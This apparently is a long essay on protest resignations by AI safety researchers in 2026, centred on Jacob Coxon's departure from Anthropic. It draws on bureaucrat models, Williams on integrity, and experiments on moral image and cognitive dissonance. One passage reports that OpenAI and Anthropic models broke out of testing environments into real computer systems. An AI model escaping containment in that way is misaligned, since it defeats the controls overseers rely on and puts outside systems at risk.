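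Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals. He feared that it would, reasoning that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He is therefore a witness to what his colleagues believed and to the pressure they worked under, but his forecast is an opinion that outsiders could have reached themselves.

By his account, he gave up his Anthropic equity to say it, because he had been there for four months and the equity would have vested after six. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he accused just as sharply. Critics could also use his short stay against him. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, cites another report that he had joined only in July, and critics who put his time there at six weeks.

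An audience can misread even a very clear resignation, and some readers of this one got the opposite impression. Huamani (2026) correctly stated in *'Gambling with our lives'*, an Associated Press report, that the person who resigned had spent three years at the two companies combined, but the headline in Fortune put him at "the lab" for all three.

Coxon seems not to have published a forecast of his resignation's effects, so nobody can check whether he overestimated them. His aims are clearer, since according to Fortune (2026) he called on other researchers at AI laboratories, including his former colleagues, to follow his lead. He also wrote that slowing down might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

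### How the post spread

The posts had more than 100 million views overnight, more than 115 million when Axios published its interview, and 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that public attention to AI risk had surged in the days after the announcement. View counts measure attention only roughly, because one person can account for several views and many who saw the posts will have scrolled past them.

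Still, earlier resignations drew far fewer views than Coxon's. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", his post reached about 1 million views. Leike's reached 6.1 million and Coxon's about 100 million. The average of the three is about 36 million, but Coxon's figure makes up most of the total. A researcher thinking of resigning next year would do better to expect an audience like Leike's, which is the median. Even that may be too high, because journalists noticed all three of these resignations.

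Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already given much the same warning, and he offers several possible reasons why this one may have spread. One is that Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, so a warning about AI companies found an angry audience. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Another is an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily, the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

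In paddo's view the replies made the difference. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent. Other Anthropic researchers called the account broadly accurate. Outsiders have reason to take a resignation more seriously when people still at the company confirm the departing employee's claims, and this probably mattered a lot to readers who had wondered whether Coxon was just disgruntled. The replies can't explain all of the spread, however, because the posts had already travelled very far by the time Hubinger replied the next day.

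According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the posts appeared, which suggests that he had arranged the coverage in advance. Most people with an important announcement do the same, but it means that his resignation was announced with more planning than many others.

### From attention to policy

The surge had two other causes besides the resignation. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced during the summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered these escapes in July, along with nationwide protests against data centres and an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter that month, including OpenAI's chief scientist and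 co-founders of Anthropic.

It is harder to tell whether Coxon's resignation led to the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that these calls added to public attention in the week after his post. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon may have prompted the essay, or at least influenced its timing. But co-founders of the company had signed the July letter, so the idea of pacing was not new to its leaders.

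The timing is fairly good evidence that Coxon increased attention. The model escapes, the letter and the anger about data centres had been there for weeks or months, but attention jumped within days of his post. Timing is much weaker evidence of an effect on policy, which takes longer to change and has more causes.

Politicians reacted almost at once. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that he was already drafting one, so Coxon could not take much credit for it. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg found that no earlier warning from inside the industry had produced such a quick response from both American parties, although the response consisted of statements and plans.

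At the companies, agreeing with Coxon clearly did not mean doing what he suggested. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The newsletter that reported the surge in attention also reported OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described the companies as going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

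Governments and companies did more over the autumn. By the end of September the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI and companies were discussing whether to audit one another, and by mid-October six companies had signed an accord with the White House (Center for AI Safety, 2026). The AI Safety Newsletter (2026) reported that the US midterm elections in November favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Coxon would presumably welcome all of this, but he may have had little to do with it, since governments rarely arrange talks with a rival power in three weeks and voters were also concerned about electricity bills and data centres. By December no government had imposed the temporary ban he had raised.

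Coxon got far more attention than anyone who had previously left an AI company, and perhaps the largest audience that a resignation has ever had. Three months later, the halt he had suggested had not happened. A leaver who had predicted the attention but not a halt would have been right so far.

### Who leaves and who waits

A resignation also takes someone out of the organisation. In *Quitting in Protest*, Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020) built a mathematical model of what this does to a government agency. The model has two players, a president and a bureaucrat, and two periods with an election in between. Policies are points on a line, with the status quo at zero. The bureaucrat's favourite policy, b, and a friendly president's, r, are both to the right of zero, and a hostile president's is to the left.

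Some bureaucrats are "zealots", who care about policy, and others are "slackers", who care only about having a job. A zealot may choose to put in little effort, but she can't become a slacker. The bureaucrat in post at the start is a zealot.

In each period, the president and the bureaucrat both decide how hard to work on a proposal. Effort, a number e between 0 and 1, is the chance of coming up with a workable proposal, and it reduces that person's payoff by e². The president then chooses a policy from the available proposals or keeps the status quo. After that, the bureaucrat either helps carry out the president's choice or quits. If she quits, a slacker takes her place and the policy goes ahead anyway.

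A policy x is worth |b| − |b − x| to a zealot, which is how much closer it is to her favourite than the status quo. If she stays, she gets this amount, and it is negative for a policy she thinks worse than the status quo. If she quits she gets zero, because in the model a bad policy hurts her only when she has a part in it. But quitting also costs her the chance to shape policy in the second period. If V is the value of that chance, she quits when

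|b − x| − |b| > V

or, in words, when carrying out the policy would cost her more than she can hope to gain by staying on. V can't be negative, since she could always do no work in the second period and quit then.

Suppose a hostile president imposes a policy at −0.2. Every zealot on the right then loses exactly 0.2 by staying, however far to the right she is, so the policy doesn't hurt moderates more. They leave because they would gain less under a friendly president. An extremist wants a bigger change from the status quo, so she has a better reason to wait for a friendly president.

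An example shows how large the difference can be. Let r be 0.75, and let a friendly president have an even chance of winning the election. Take a moderate whose favourite policy is 0.5. Solving the model for the second period, a friendly president would succeed with his own proposal one time in three, and that policy is worth 0.25 to her. When he fails, she has a one in six chance of producing her own favourite, which is worth 0.5. Her effort costs 1/36. If a friendly president wins, she can therefore expect

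1/3 × 0.25 + 2/3 × 1/6 × 0.5 − 1/36 ≈ 0.11

With only an even chance of that, V is about 0.06, which is less than the 0.2 she would lose now, so she quits. For an extremist whose favourite policy is 1.5, the same calculation gives a V of about 0.25, and she stays.

Cameron and de Figueiredo call the extremist's strategy "wait them out". They also find a small group of very moderate bureaucrats who stay because "I can make a difference" when a friendly president has gone too far for them. If the policy is only slightly worse than the status quo, they put up with it, hoping to get a more moderate one adopted later. Most very moderate zealots quit in this situation too.

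### What the agency loses

In the model, a president who drives people out loses little, because Cameron and de Figueiredo assume that he already has the policy he wants and that slackers are willing to carry it out. A later president from the other party loses more, because the zealots who would have helped him have left and he has to develop policy alone. As power alternates between the parties, moderates leave under each, and in the starkest version the agency ends up with only extremists and slackers. Presidents still gain from imposing their own policies, so the prospect of resignations does not restrain them.

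In the model, resigning can make sense for a person who knows it will change nothing, as long as she cares enough about not taking part. The model can't show that protest resignations are useless, because its designers assumed that quitting never stops a policy and left out any effect on public opinion.

The prediction about moderates is also less certain than the reasoning behind it. Cameron and de Figueiredo themselves cite studies finding that departures rise after a change of party, especially among senior officials and those whose views differ most from the new president's, which seems to contradict the idea that extremists wait. The studies don't refute the model, because they count everyone who leaves, including people who retire or whom the new administration pushes aside. But they are a reason not to rely on it to predict who will resign.

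In a Marginal Revolution post on resigning, the economist Alex Tabarrok also worries about losing scrupulous staff, writing that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection." He thinks someone who stays can still insist on written orders, bring in an inspector general or form alliances that will outlast the politicians in charge.

The damage depends on who replaces the people who resign. Suppose 20 of an organisation's 100 employees would refuse to sign off something dangerous, and 10 of those 20 resign. If one in five of their replacements would also refuse, the number falls from 20 to 12. If the publicity puts such people off applying, it may fall to 10. Those who resign can lower it further by urging colleagues to follow them, as Coxon did. They may accept that loss if they think the company will then find it harder to recruit good people.

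Tabarrok's argument also depends on the people who stay remaining scrupulous, and he warned that staying corrupts. If five of the 10 who might leave would have stopped objecting within two years had they stayed, the organisation loses only five effective objectors when they go. Nobody has measured how quickly people who stay stop objecting, so the size of the loss is as uncertain as the good that people do outside after leaving.

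In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, a bureaucrat who quits has no further influence on policy. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, used a large set of LinkedIn profiles to track where US federal employees went during presidential transitions. Policy-motivated staff went disproportionately to non-profits, where they continued to influence policy from outside. This weakens the assumption that leaving means giving up influence, although the agency still loses the person, and a move to a campaigning organisation is easier to see on LinkedIn than any effect on a law.

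### Anthropic as an exit

Some people who resign in protest start a competing organization. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its leaders and started their own company in 2021. They made their case mainly by trying to show that an AI company could put safety first, rather than by protesting publicly. Five years later, people still disagree about whether they made AI safer.

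On the favourable reading, Anthropic's founders kept their influence after leaving and increased it. They could study the safety of the most capable models because they were building such models, and they could set standards that competitors would feel pressure to match, which supporters call a "race to the top". They also gave people who resigned later a place to work. When Leike lost confidence in OpenAI, he could continue the same research at Anthropic, which was well funded. Without Anthropic, he might have had to choose between staying at OpenAI and giving up that research.

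Critics answer that the founders added another competitor to a race they said was dangerous. They say the new company attracted engineers and investors who cared about safety, then used much of their talent and money to make AI more capable. They also say the company has not kept setting a good example. The Next Web notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a voluntary commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. Coxon made a related criticism when he wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He was leaving because he objected to much the same reasoning that had led the founders to start the company.

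Critics also point out that Amodei and several colleagues had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, the models that showed how much language models improved when they were made bigger. That matters for how far to trust their judgement about racing, but it is little evidence of what their exit changed, because they did that work before they left.

The disagreement depends on what OpenAI and the rest of the industry would have done if the founders had stayed. If they could have slowed OpenAI down, their exit did harm. If they would have lost every argument, as they evidently expected to, then the safety research at Anthropic may be a real gain, unless a new rival made OpenAI hurry. The founders took part in those arguments and knew better than any outsider how often they lost. But they have also built a very valuable company on the belief that leaving was right, which gives them a strong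 reason to remember the arguments as hopeless.

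## The wish for clean hands

Some people resign without expecting to change anything, because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong. Critics accuse them of caring more about their own virtue than about the people who get hurt. Wanting to leave may also affect how much good they think they could do by staying.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In Williams's example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and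 biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will hire someone else. He knows that the other candidate has no such scruples and would probably push the research faster, which is partly why he wants George to have the job.

Williams thought utilitarians would find it obvious that George should accept, while many other people would wonder whether that could be right. His main complaint was that the utilitarian calculation leaves out something most people believe, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do. Utilitarians also hold people responsible for whatever they knowingly fail to prevent, which Williams called negative responsibility. On that view, George is responsible for the faster research if he turns the job down. Williams objected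 that this overlooks the rival, who has his own intentions and would be the one doing the work.

Williams used the case to argue that utilitarians can't make sense of integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. If he has to drop it whenever another person's plans change which action would do the most good, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and he becomes a means to the best overall outcome.

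Williams did not think a person should always refuse. In his second case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, kills one himself. Williams allowed that Jim perhaps should kill the captive, and denied only that this was obvious. So integrity gives people a reason to refuse, but a large enough harm can outweigh it.

George knows what will happen if he refuses, because Williams wrote the story that way. An engineer at an AI company has to guess who would replace her and how much that person would object to. Unlike George, she can therefore go wrong by guessing whatever makes leaving easier.

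### The charge of moral self-indulgence

If George turns the job down, a critic could say that he is keeping his hands clean while others suffer for it. Williams's later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981) takes up this charge and cites a phrase for it from a discussion by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue".

Williams argued that the charge of self-indulgence is about motive, so a critic can't establish it just by showing that a refusal made things worse. Someone who dies bravely in a hopeless cause may be foolish, but few people would call him self-indulgent. A utilitarian can also be self-indulgent. Williams imagined a man who abandons a dependent for the sake of the general good, and who seems to care less about other people than about "himself caring about other people".

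A generous man thinks about what someone needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Williams compared a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. Both may do the same thing on a given day, but Williams expected their conduct to diverge eventually because they attend to different things.

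He concluded that integrity isn't a motive. People show integrity when they act on their deepest commitments, which are about something other than themselves. An engineer who resigns because she thinks a system could kill people is thinking about the system and the people. She is thinking about herself if she resigns because she wants to be someone who would resign over such a thing.

The thought "not through me" is harder to classify, since it is plainly about oneself. Williams said that these words don't express any particular motive. A person may say them out of fear of contamination, out of pride, or because he has other strong reasons not to do the thing and knows that he is refusing.

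This is a good answer to anyone who sees vanity in every refusal that involves sacrifice, but it doesn't help much with judging a particular person. Williams admitted that it is not "in the least easy" to tell which motive is at work, in someone else or in oneself. He did think that a large sacrifice counts as some evidence against self-indulgence, though a person can make one while admiring himself.

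### Public office and dictatorship

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the problem of "dirty hands" its modern form in a 1973 essay. In one of his examples, a political leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who may know where bombs are hidden in blocks of flats. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order and still be guilty of a serious wrong. In his view, a good politician would give the order and feel guilty. One who felt nothing would be a worse person, and one who refused in order to stay innocent might be failing the people who elected him.

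Williams treated the politician's problem as separate from George's. Politicians have accepted a relationship of trust with people who expect results from them, and international affairs in particular are less governed by ordinary moral expectations. George owes nobody results at the laboratory. The head of a safety team is somewhere between the two. If colleagues and the public rely on her to stop a dangerous release, her wish to stay innocent counts for less than George's. But on Walzer's argument, if she stays and takes part in a wrong, her part in it is still wrong even if staying was for the best.

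In a 1964 lecture on personal responsibility under dictatorship, Hannah Arendt defended the Germans who refused to take part in public life under the Nazis. In her account, they asked whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things, and decided that they could not. Others had kept their posts and later said they had done so to prevent something worse. Arendt answered that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil.

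She also rejected the charge that those who refused were irresponsible. She argued that people can be responsible for political events only if they have some power over them, and that admitting one has none takes honesty. The refusers she described therefore had an accurate and rather bleak view of their influence. She did add that a dictator would be helpless if enough people withdrew their support, but no single person could count on that.

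Arendt's argument applies only loosely to a technology company. The officials she described were being asked to help with persecution and murder, under a government that crushed opposition. An AI researcher can usually object without danger, and often objects to a risk that informed people disagree about. Arendt's reasoning applies more the closer the researcher's own task is to the wrong. Marginal Revolution similarly distinguishes being ordered to do wrong from failing to do right, which is usually the lesser offence.

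### When the motive becomes a bias

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to stay at her company and try to get a dangerous release delayed, and disinterested people who know the company well would put her chance of success at one in five. She could agree with them and still resign because she isn't willing to work on the system for those odds. Others may disagree with her priorities, but she has shown no bias. If she wants to leave and comes to believe she has no chance, her wish to leave has distorted her view of the consequences.

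The error matters even if she would have resigned either way. She will probably tell her colleagues that staying is pointless, and some of them may have a better chance than she did. If they resign too, they add to the adverse selection that worries critics of principled resignation.

Someone who needs her protest resignation to do good has a strong reason to believe that it will. She may therefore be more biased than someone who admits that she wants clean hands, who has less need for that belief.

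Williams noticed this kind of reasoning among philosophers. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he observed that utilitarians who want to reach the respectable conclusion often appeal to remote effects, claiming for example that one lie will make people all over the world less disposed to tell the truth. They would never accept such weak evidence for a conclusion they disliked. In a later essay, he found the same fault in their opponents. People who refuse on principle to give in to a hijacker like to add that hijackers don't keep their promises anyway. Williams called this "a cop-out", because hijackers probably would keep them sometimes. He thought both sides were looking for an argument from consequences to support a feeling that was never based on consequences.

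People who resign can use similar arguments, such as "they would have ignored me anyway" and "my going will shake the board." Both may be true, but someone who already wants to leave is likely to check them less carefully. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning describes the same uneven search for support.

One way to check for this bias is to imagine a change that affects the distaste but not the facts. George could ask how fast his rival would work if the laboratory made vaccines. If he judges the man zealous when the work is vaccines but lazy when it is weapons, with no new information about him, then his distaste for the job is influencing his estimate. The engineer could ask how likely a colleague with the same job and access to managers would be to do some good by staying. If she thinks the colleague could, she needs a reason why she herself couldn't.

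Strong moral feelings are not themselves a sign of bias. Critics sometimes call a refusal squeamish, as if the person were just avoiding an unpleasant experience. Williams answered that someone who feels revulsion at an act usually takes the feeling to indicate that the act is wrong. An employee's revulsion can be a good reason to look harder at what the company is doing, but it is much weaker evidence about who will replace her if she resigns.

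### Paying to leave quietly

Some people refuse or withdraw because of how they will look. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested how much this matters in a "dictator game", where one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In their first study, 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University each divided $10 with another student in the room. Neither knew who the other was. After deciding, but before the other student had heard about the game, the divider got a new offer. She could take $9 and leave, and the other student would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

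Someone who cares only about how much money she and the other student get has no reason to accept $9 to leave, because she could stay and keep all $10, or keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 participants took the offer, as did 9 of 21 in a second study, for a total of 20 out of 61, or about a third. Of the 43 people across both studies who had planned to give something, 17 left instead.

The second study also included a version in which the other student would never learn of the game, whatever the divider chose, and so had nothing to expect. A note described any gift as additional payment for the student's time. Only 1 of 24 dividers paid to leave this version, although 11 of them had decided to give nothing. If people had been leaving just to escape a difficult choice, or because the experimenters seemed to want it, they should have left this version about as often as the other one.

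Dana and colleagues suggest a simple formula for this, based on work by Battigalli and Dufwenberg:

U = X − m − α|μ − m|

Here U is how well the outcome suits the divider, X is the money she starts with, m is what she gives, μ is what she thinks the other person expects, and α is how much she minds departing from that expectation. Suppose she has $10 and thinks the other student expects $5. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 5α to her and giving $5 is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because the other student then knows nothing and so expects no money. She should therefore pay to leave whenever α is above 0.2, even if it is high enough that she would otherwise have given half. The formula leaves out any real concern for the other person, which some dividers probably had, since 26 of the 61 stayed and gave money away.

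The people who left gave up a dollar and did the other student no good, so making a sacrifice doesn't prove that someone cares about outcomes. But the groups were small, and giving up a dollar is weak evidence of how people act when their career is at stake.

A protest resignation is also nearly the reverse of this exit. The students paid so that nobody would know there had been anything to decide, whereas someone who resigns in protest makes the decision public. The experiment is a better model of an employee who moves to another company before anyone asks her to take a position. It may also fit some employees who stay but avoid the meeting where they would hear about a failed safety test. The paper describes similar avoidance in a 1973 study by Gaertner, in which a caller whose voice suggested that he was Black rang white Americans, apparently by mistake, and asked them to phone for a tow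 truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

### Trust as a reward for refusing

People who refuse publicly can be rewarded for it. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked Americans online about other people's answers to a moral dilemma. In the dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to save them is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. One person had said it was right to push him, and another had said it was wrong.

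Participants then played a trust game, in which they could send some of their money to one of these people. The experimenters multiplied whatever they sent, and the other person decided how much to return. With real money at stake, 144 participants sent an average of 59 per cent of their money to a person who had rejected the harm and 40 per cent to one who had endorsed it. When they could choose a partner, 74 per cent preferred the person who had rejected the harm.

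The preference depended on the kind of harm. The difference in money sent disappeared in a version where someone saves the five by switching the trolley to a track with one worker. In the larger of the two studies that used this version, 64 per cent preferred the partner who would pull the switch. When a trapped soldier begged his commander not to leave him to be tortured, participants sent more money to someone who approved of killing him than to someone who refused (64 per cent against 51). Everett and colleagues concluded that people value respect for others and their wishes more than a flat refusal to do harm.

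FORRT, an organisation that keeps a record of replications, lists one successful replication of the main finding, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. A later and larger test, reported in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), had a different result. It used 930 people's responses to versions of a dilemma about venting gas from a hospital room into a room where it would harm a soldier. Participants mostly trusted whoever agreed with them. Out of 10 credits, those who favoured the harm sent about 2.7 more to a partner who agreed with them than to one who didn't, and those who rejected it sent about 1.5 more. Because most participants favoured the harm, people who refused were trusted less overall.

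That study used one basic dilemma and excluded a third of its original 1,400 participants, mainly because they failed a question that may have been confusing. But the results were much the same with everyone included, and the researchers found the same pattern for the footbridge dilemma in a pilot study. The safest conclusion is that people often get credit for refusing, especially from those who would have refused too.

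Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, tested whether people who refuse deserve the extra trust, using a version in which a trapdoor drops the stranger onto the track. Participants sent 69 per cent of the money to partners who rejected the harm and 58 per cent to those who accepted it, but the two groups returned almost identical shares, 33 and 34 per cent. In a second experiment, on generosity, people expected those who rejected the harm to give away 30 per cent of a small sum and those who accepted it to give 24 per cent, but they actually gave 22 and 24 per cent. Only 72 people decided how much money to return, so a small difference could have gone undetected. Still, the refusers' better image seems to have had little to do with how they treated strangers.

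The reward for someone who resigns in protest probably depends on who she spends time with. Critics of AI companies are likely to trust her more, while former colleagues who think the work is necessary may trust her less. Someone who stays can earn the same kind of approval inside the company. So the wish to look good can bias a person toward leaving or staying, depending on whose opinion she values.

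None of these experiments measured what people believed about the effects of refusing, so they are evidence of a possible motive but not of a bias. The participants were also judging answers to imaginary cases. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) starts from the problem that nobody knows how well such answers reflect real decisions.

### Mixed motives

Most people who resign have several reasons. An engineer may object to a release, be exhausted after two years of arguing about safety, resent a manager who promoted someone else, and have an offer from a university. She may also like the idea of being in the news.

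Looking for her one "real" reason is usually a mistake, because she may have needed more than one to leave. If she would have stayed without the objection, then the objection mattered, even if she would also have stayed without the university's offer. The offer may have determined when she was able to act on a belief she had held for a year. But if she would have taken the university job even without the objection, then the objection explains her letter but not why she left.

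The reasons can also cause one another. She may be exhausted from losing arguments about safety, and she may have missed the promotion because she kept raising the subject. A critic who calls her burned out or bitter could be describing the effects of the problem she is reporting.

Each of these motives can affect what a person who resigns believes, as well as her decision. Someone who is exhausted has a reason to believe that more effort would be useless, and someone with a grievance has a reason to think badly of her managers. Public standing differs in that it grows with the importance of the story, so someone who wants it has a reason to believe that the danger is great and that her departure matters. A person who recognises several of these motives in herself should ask someone who doesn't share them to check her estimates.

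### Signs of what a leaver wanted

Outsiders can observe conduct but not motives. A person who mainly wants clean hands has what she wanted once she stops taking part, while someone who mainly wants a different outcome still has most of the work ahead of her.

| What to look at | Fits a wish for clean hands | Fits a concern for outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests before leaving | To move off the work she objects to | For a specific change that would make her stay |
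| Manner of leaving | Quietly, or with one short statement | With facts and proposals for people who can act on them |
| Timing | As soon as she would have to take part | While the decision is still open |
| Next job | Anything free of the objection | Work on the same problem |
| Effort afterwards | Little further involvement | Continued work, including work that nobody notices |

The three General Electric engineers who went on to campaign against nuclear power fit the right-hand column well. A person who wants admiration may also fit much of it, since publicity is as useful to her as it is to a cause. Unglamorous work is better evidence, because someone who spends three years helping to draft technical standards, long after press coverage has ended, is probably not doing it for the attention.

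Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Someone who resigns may stay quiet because she is ill or has signed a confidentiality agreement. She may take the first job that will sponsor her visa because she needs it. A job at a rival company can be both very well paid and the best place to continue her research, as it probably was for Jan Leike at Anthropic. People can also want clean hands and care about outcomes.

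### Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at leading AI companies publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. The two best-known departures that month were Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig's from OpenAI.

Sharma's public letter described AI as only one of several connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions, and said he hoped to study poetry. The letter made no specific demand of Anthropic. By the signs above, this looks more like a wish to live by his own values than an attempt to change the company's policy. But an exhausted person could write the same letter and make the same plans. Sharma had also worked on safety research at Anthropic, and a person may reasonably decide that he has done his share.

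Hitzig, an economist and poet, explained her resignation in an essay for the New York Times as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She worried that users had told the chatbot very private things and that the company would come under pressure to exploit them, though she said she did not consider advertising immoral in itself. She proposed other ways to pay for the service and to control the use of people's data. This fits a concern for outcomes better, because she named one decision and offered alternatives to it. However, an essay in a national newspaper also raises its writer's standing, and she had an academic position, so she may have given up less by leaving than some colleagues would have. How much work each of them puts into these problems over the next few years would be better evidence than either text.

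Jacob Coxon, who gave up his unvested Anthropic equity when he resigned, told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The sacrifice is good evidence that he wasn't trying to get as much money as possible from that job, since he could have waited two more months and had both the money and the protest.

Giving up the equity is much weaker evidence about what he wanted instead. Someone who refuses to profit from work he thinks is wrong would do it, and so would someone who thinks the danger is too urgent to wait. Someone who wanted the public to believe him might do it too, since Axios contrasted him with people who left earlier and had presumably kept their stock. His appeal to other researchers to follow him suggests that he wanted more than clean hands. He kept his OpenAI equity, which makes a strict refusal to profit from the industry less likely,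 but outsiders can learn almost nothing from that about whether he judged the effects of leaving correctly.

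## How leavers justify the decision once it is made

Giving up equity or a career may also change what a leaver believes afterwards. Once she has resigned, everything she liked about the old job conflicts with a decision she can't easily reverse. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, people relieve the discomfort of such a conflict by changing whatever is easiest to change. She can't change the fact that she resigned, so she may come to think better of leaving and worse of staying. Adjusting beliefs after a choice so that the choice looks right is called self-justification.

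The pressure to justify oneself should be strongest after a decision like a protest resignation. The leaver gave up a job, so she has a loss to explain. She announced her decision publicly, so she can't pretend that she never objected. And she chose to leave, so she can't blame her employer for forcing her out.

Some of the resulting adjustments are harmless, such as when a leaver decides that she cares less about money than she used to think. But she is biased if, without new evidence, she comes to believe that the company is more reckless, or that her resignation achieved more, than she thought when she left.

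### Brehm's experiment and the objection to it

In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products such as toasters and coffee-makers, let each woman choose one of two products to keep, and then asked her to rate everything again. On average, the women rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this "spreading", and for about fifty years they took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

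Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the method produces spreading even if nobody's preferences change, because first rankings are rough. Someone who ranks one art print slightly above another but then chooses the second probably liked the second more all along than her ranking suggested. When she ranks the prints again, the second is likely to move up, whether or not choosing it changed how much she likes it.

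Suppose 100 people rank one print seventh out of fifteen and another ninth. When they choose between the two, 75 take the print they ranked higher and 25 take the other, which is about the usual split. Suppose also that nobody's taste changes, and that the 75 truly prefer the print they chose by an average of three places and the 25 by an average of one. The average true gap is then 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2 places in favour of the higher-ranked print, the same as in the first rankings.

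If the second rankings match these true preferences, the gap for the 75 grows from two places to three, which counts as one place of spreading. The 25 first ranked their chosen print two places below the other and now rank it one place above, which counts as three. The average spreading is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 places, even though choosing changed nobody's preferences.

Chen and Risen proved that spreading, in which the chosen option rises in people's rankings and the rejected one falls, occurs whenever rankings and choices both depend on stable preferences and the rankings measure those preferences imperfectly. In their experiment, 80 students ranked art prints twice. Some chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the others chose after it. The students who chose after it also showed spreading, which their choice could not have caused.

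It's easy to mistake the concerns that led someone to resign for justifications she came up with afterwards. Suppose two engineers give their company the same middling score for safety in a staff survey, and six months later one of them resigns and calls the company reckless. She may be talking herself into that view, or she may have been more worried than her colleague from the start, which a crude survey could have missed. A better test would survey the staff twice before anyone resigned. If the people who later left had already become harsher by the second survey, their resignations can't have caused that change.

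Other researchers then corrected the design in various ways. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of the corrected studies, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that unpublished failures explained it. If two groups differ by that much, the average member of the higher group scores above about 66 per cent of the lower one. At least one experiment, reported in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, found no effect when participants compared the items directly, but the 43 combined studies are much stronger evidence.

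Choosing probably changes people's preferences modestly. The choices in this research are mostly minor, and someone who has given up a career has far more to justify. But the participants were reporting how much they liked something, which is entirely up to them. A leaver's claims about what her old company is doing have to fit some facts, and this may limit how much she can change them.

### Arguing for something one opposes

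If self-justification depends on choosing freely, people who could have refused should show more of it than people who were following instructions. Psychologists have usually tested this with "induced compliance", in which participants argue for something they oppose. Those who feel free to refuse can't blame the researcher, so the theory predicts they will move further towards the position they argued for. In a well-known version from 1983, Croyle and Cooper put only 10 students in each group and got an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

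*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, after experts had approved the design. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants, of whom 3,822 were included in the main analysis. In nearly every laboratory, the unpopular proposal was an increase in tuition fees. One group of students was told to write arguments for it. A second group wrote the same arguments after a reminder that they could refuse. A third group got the reminder too, but instead suggested other topics for the university to look into.

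The reminder made people feel freer. Students who got it before arguing for higher fees rated their freedom to decline at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for those who got only instructions. But it had no significant effect on their opinions. Afterwards the first group rated the fee increase at 2.66 out of 9 and the second at 2.60, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The third group, who had not argued for higher fees, rated it at 2.14. Writing the arguments therefore made people about 0.26 standard deviations more favourable, whether or not they felt free to refuse.

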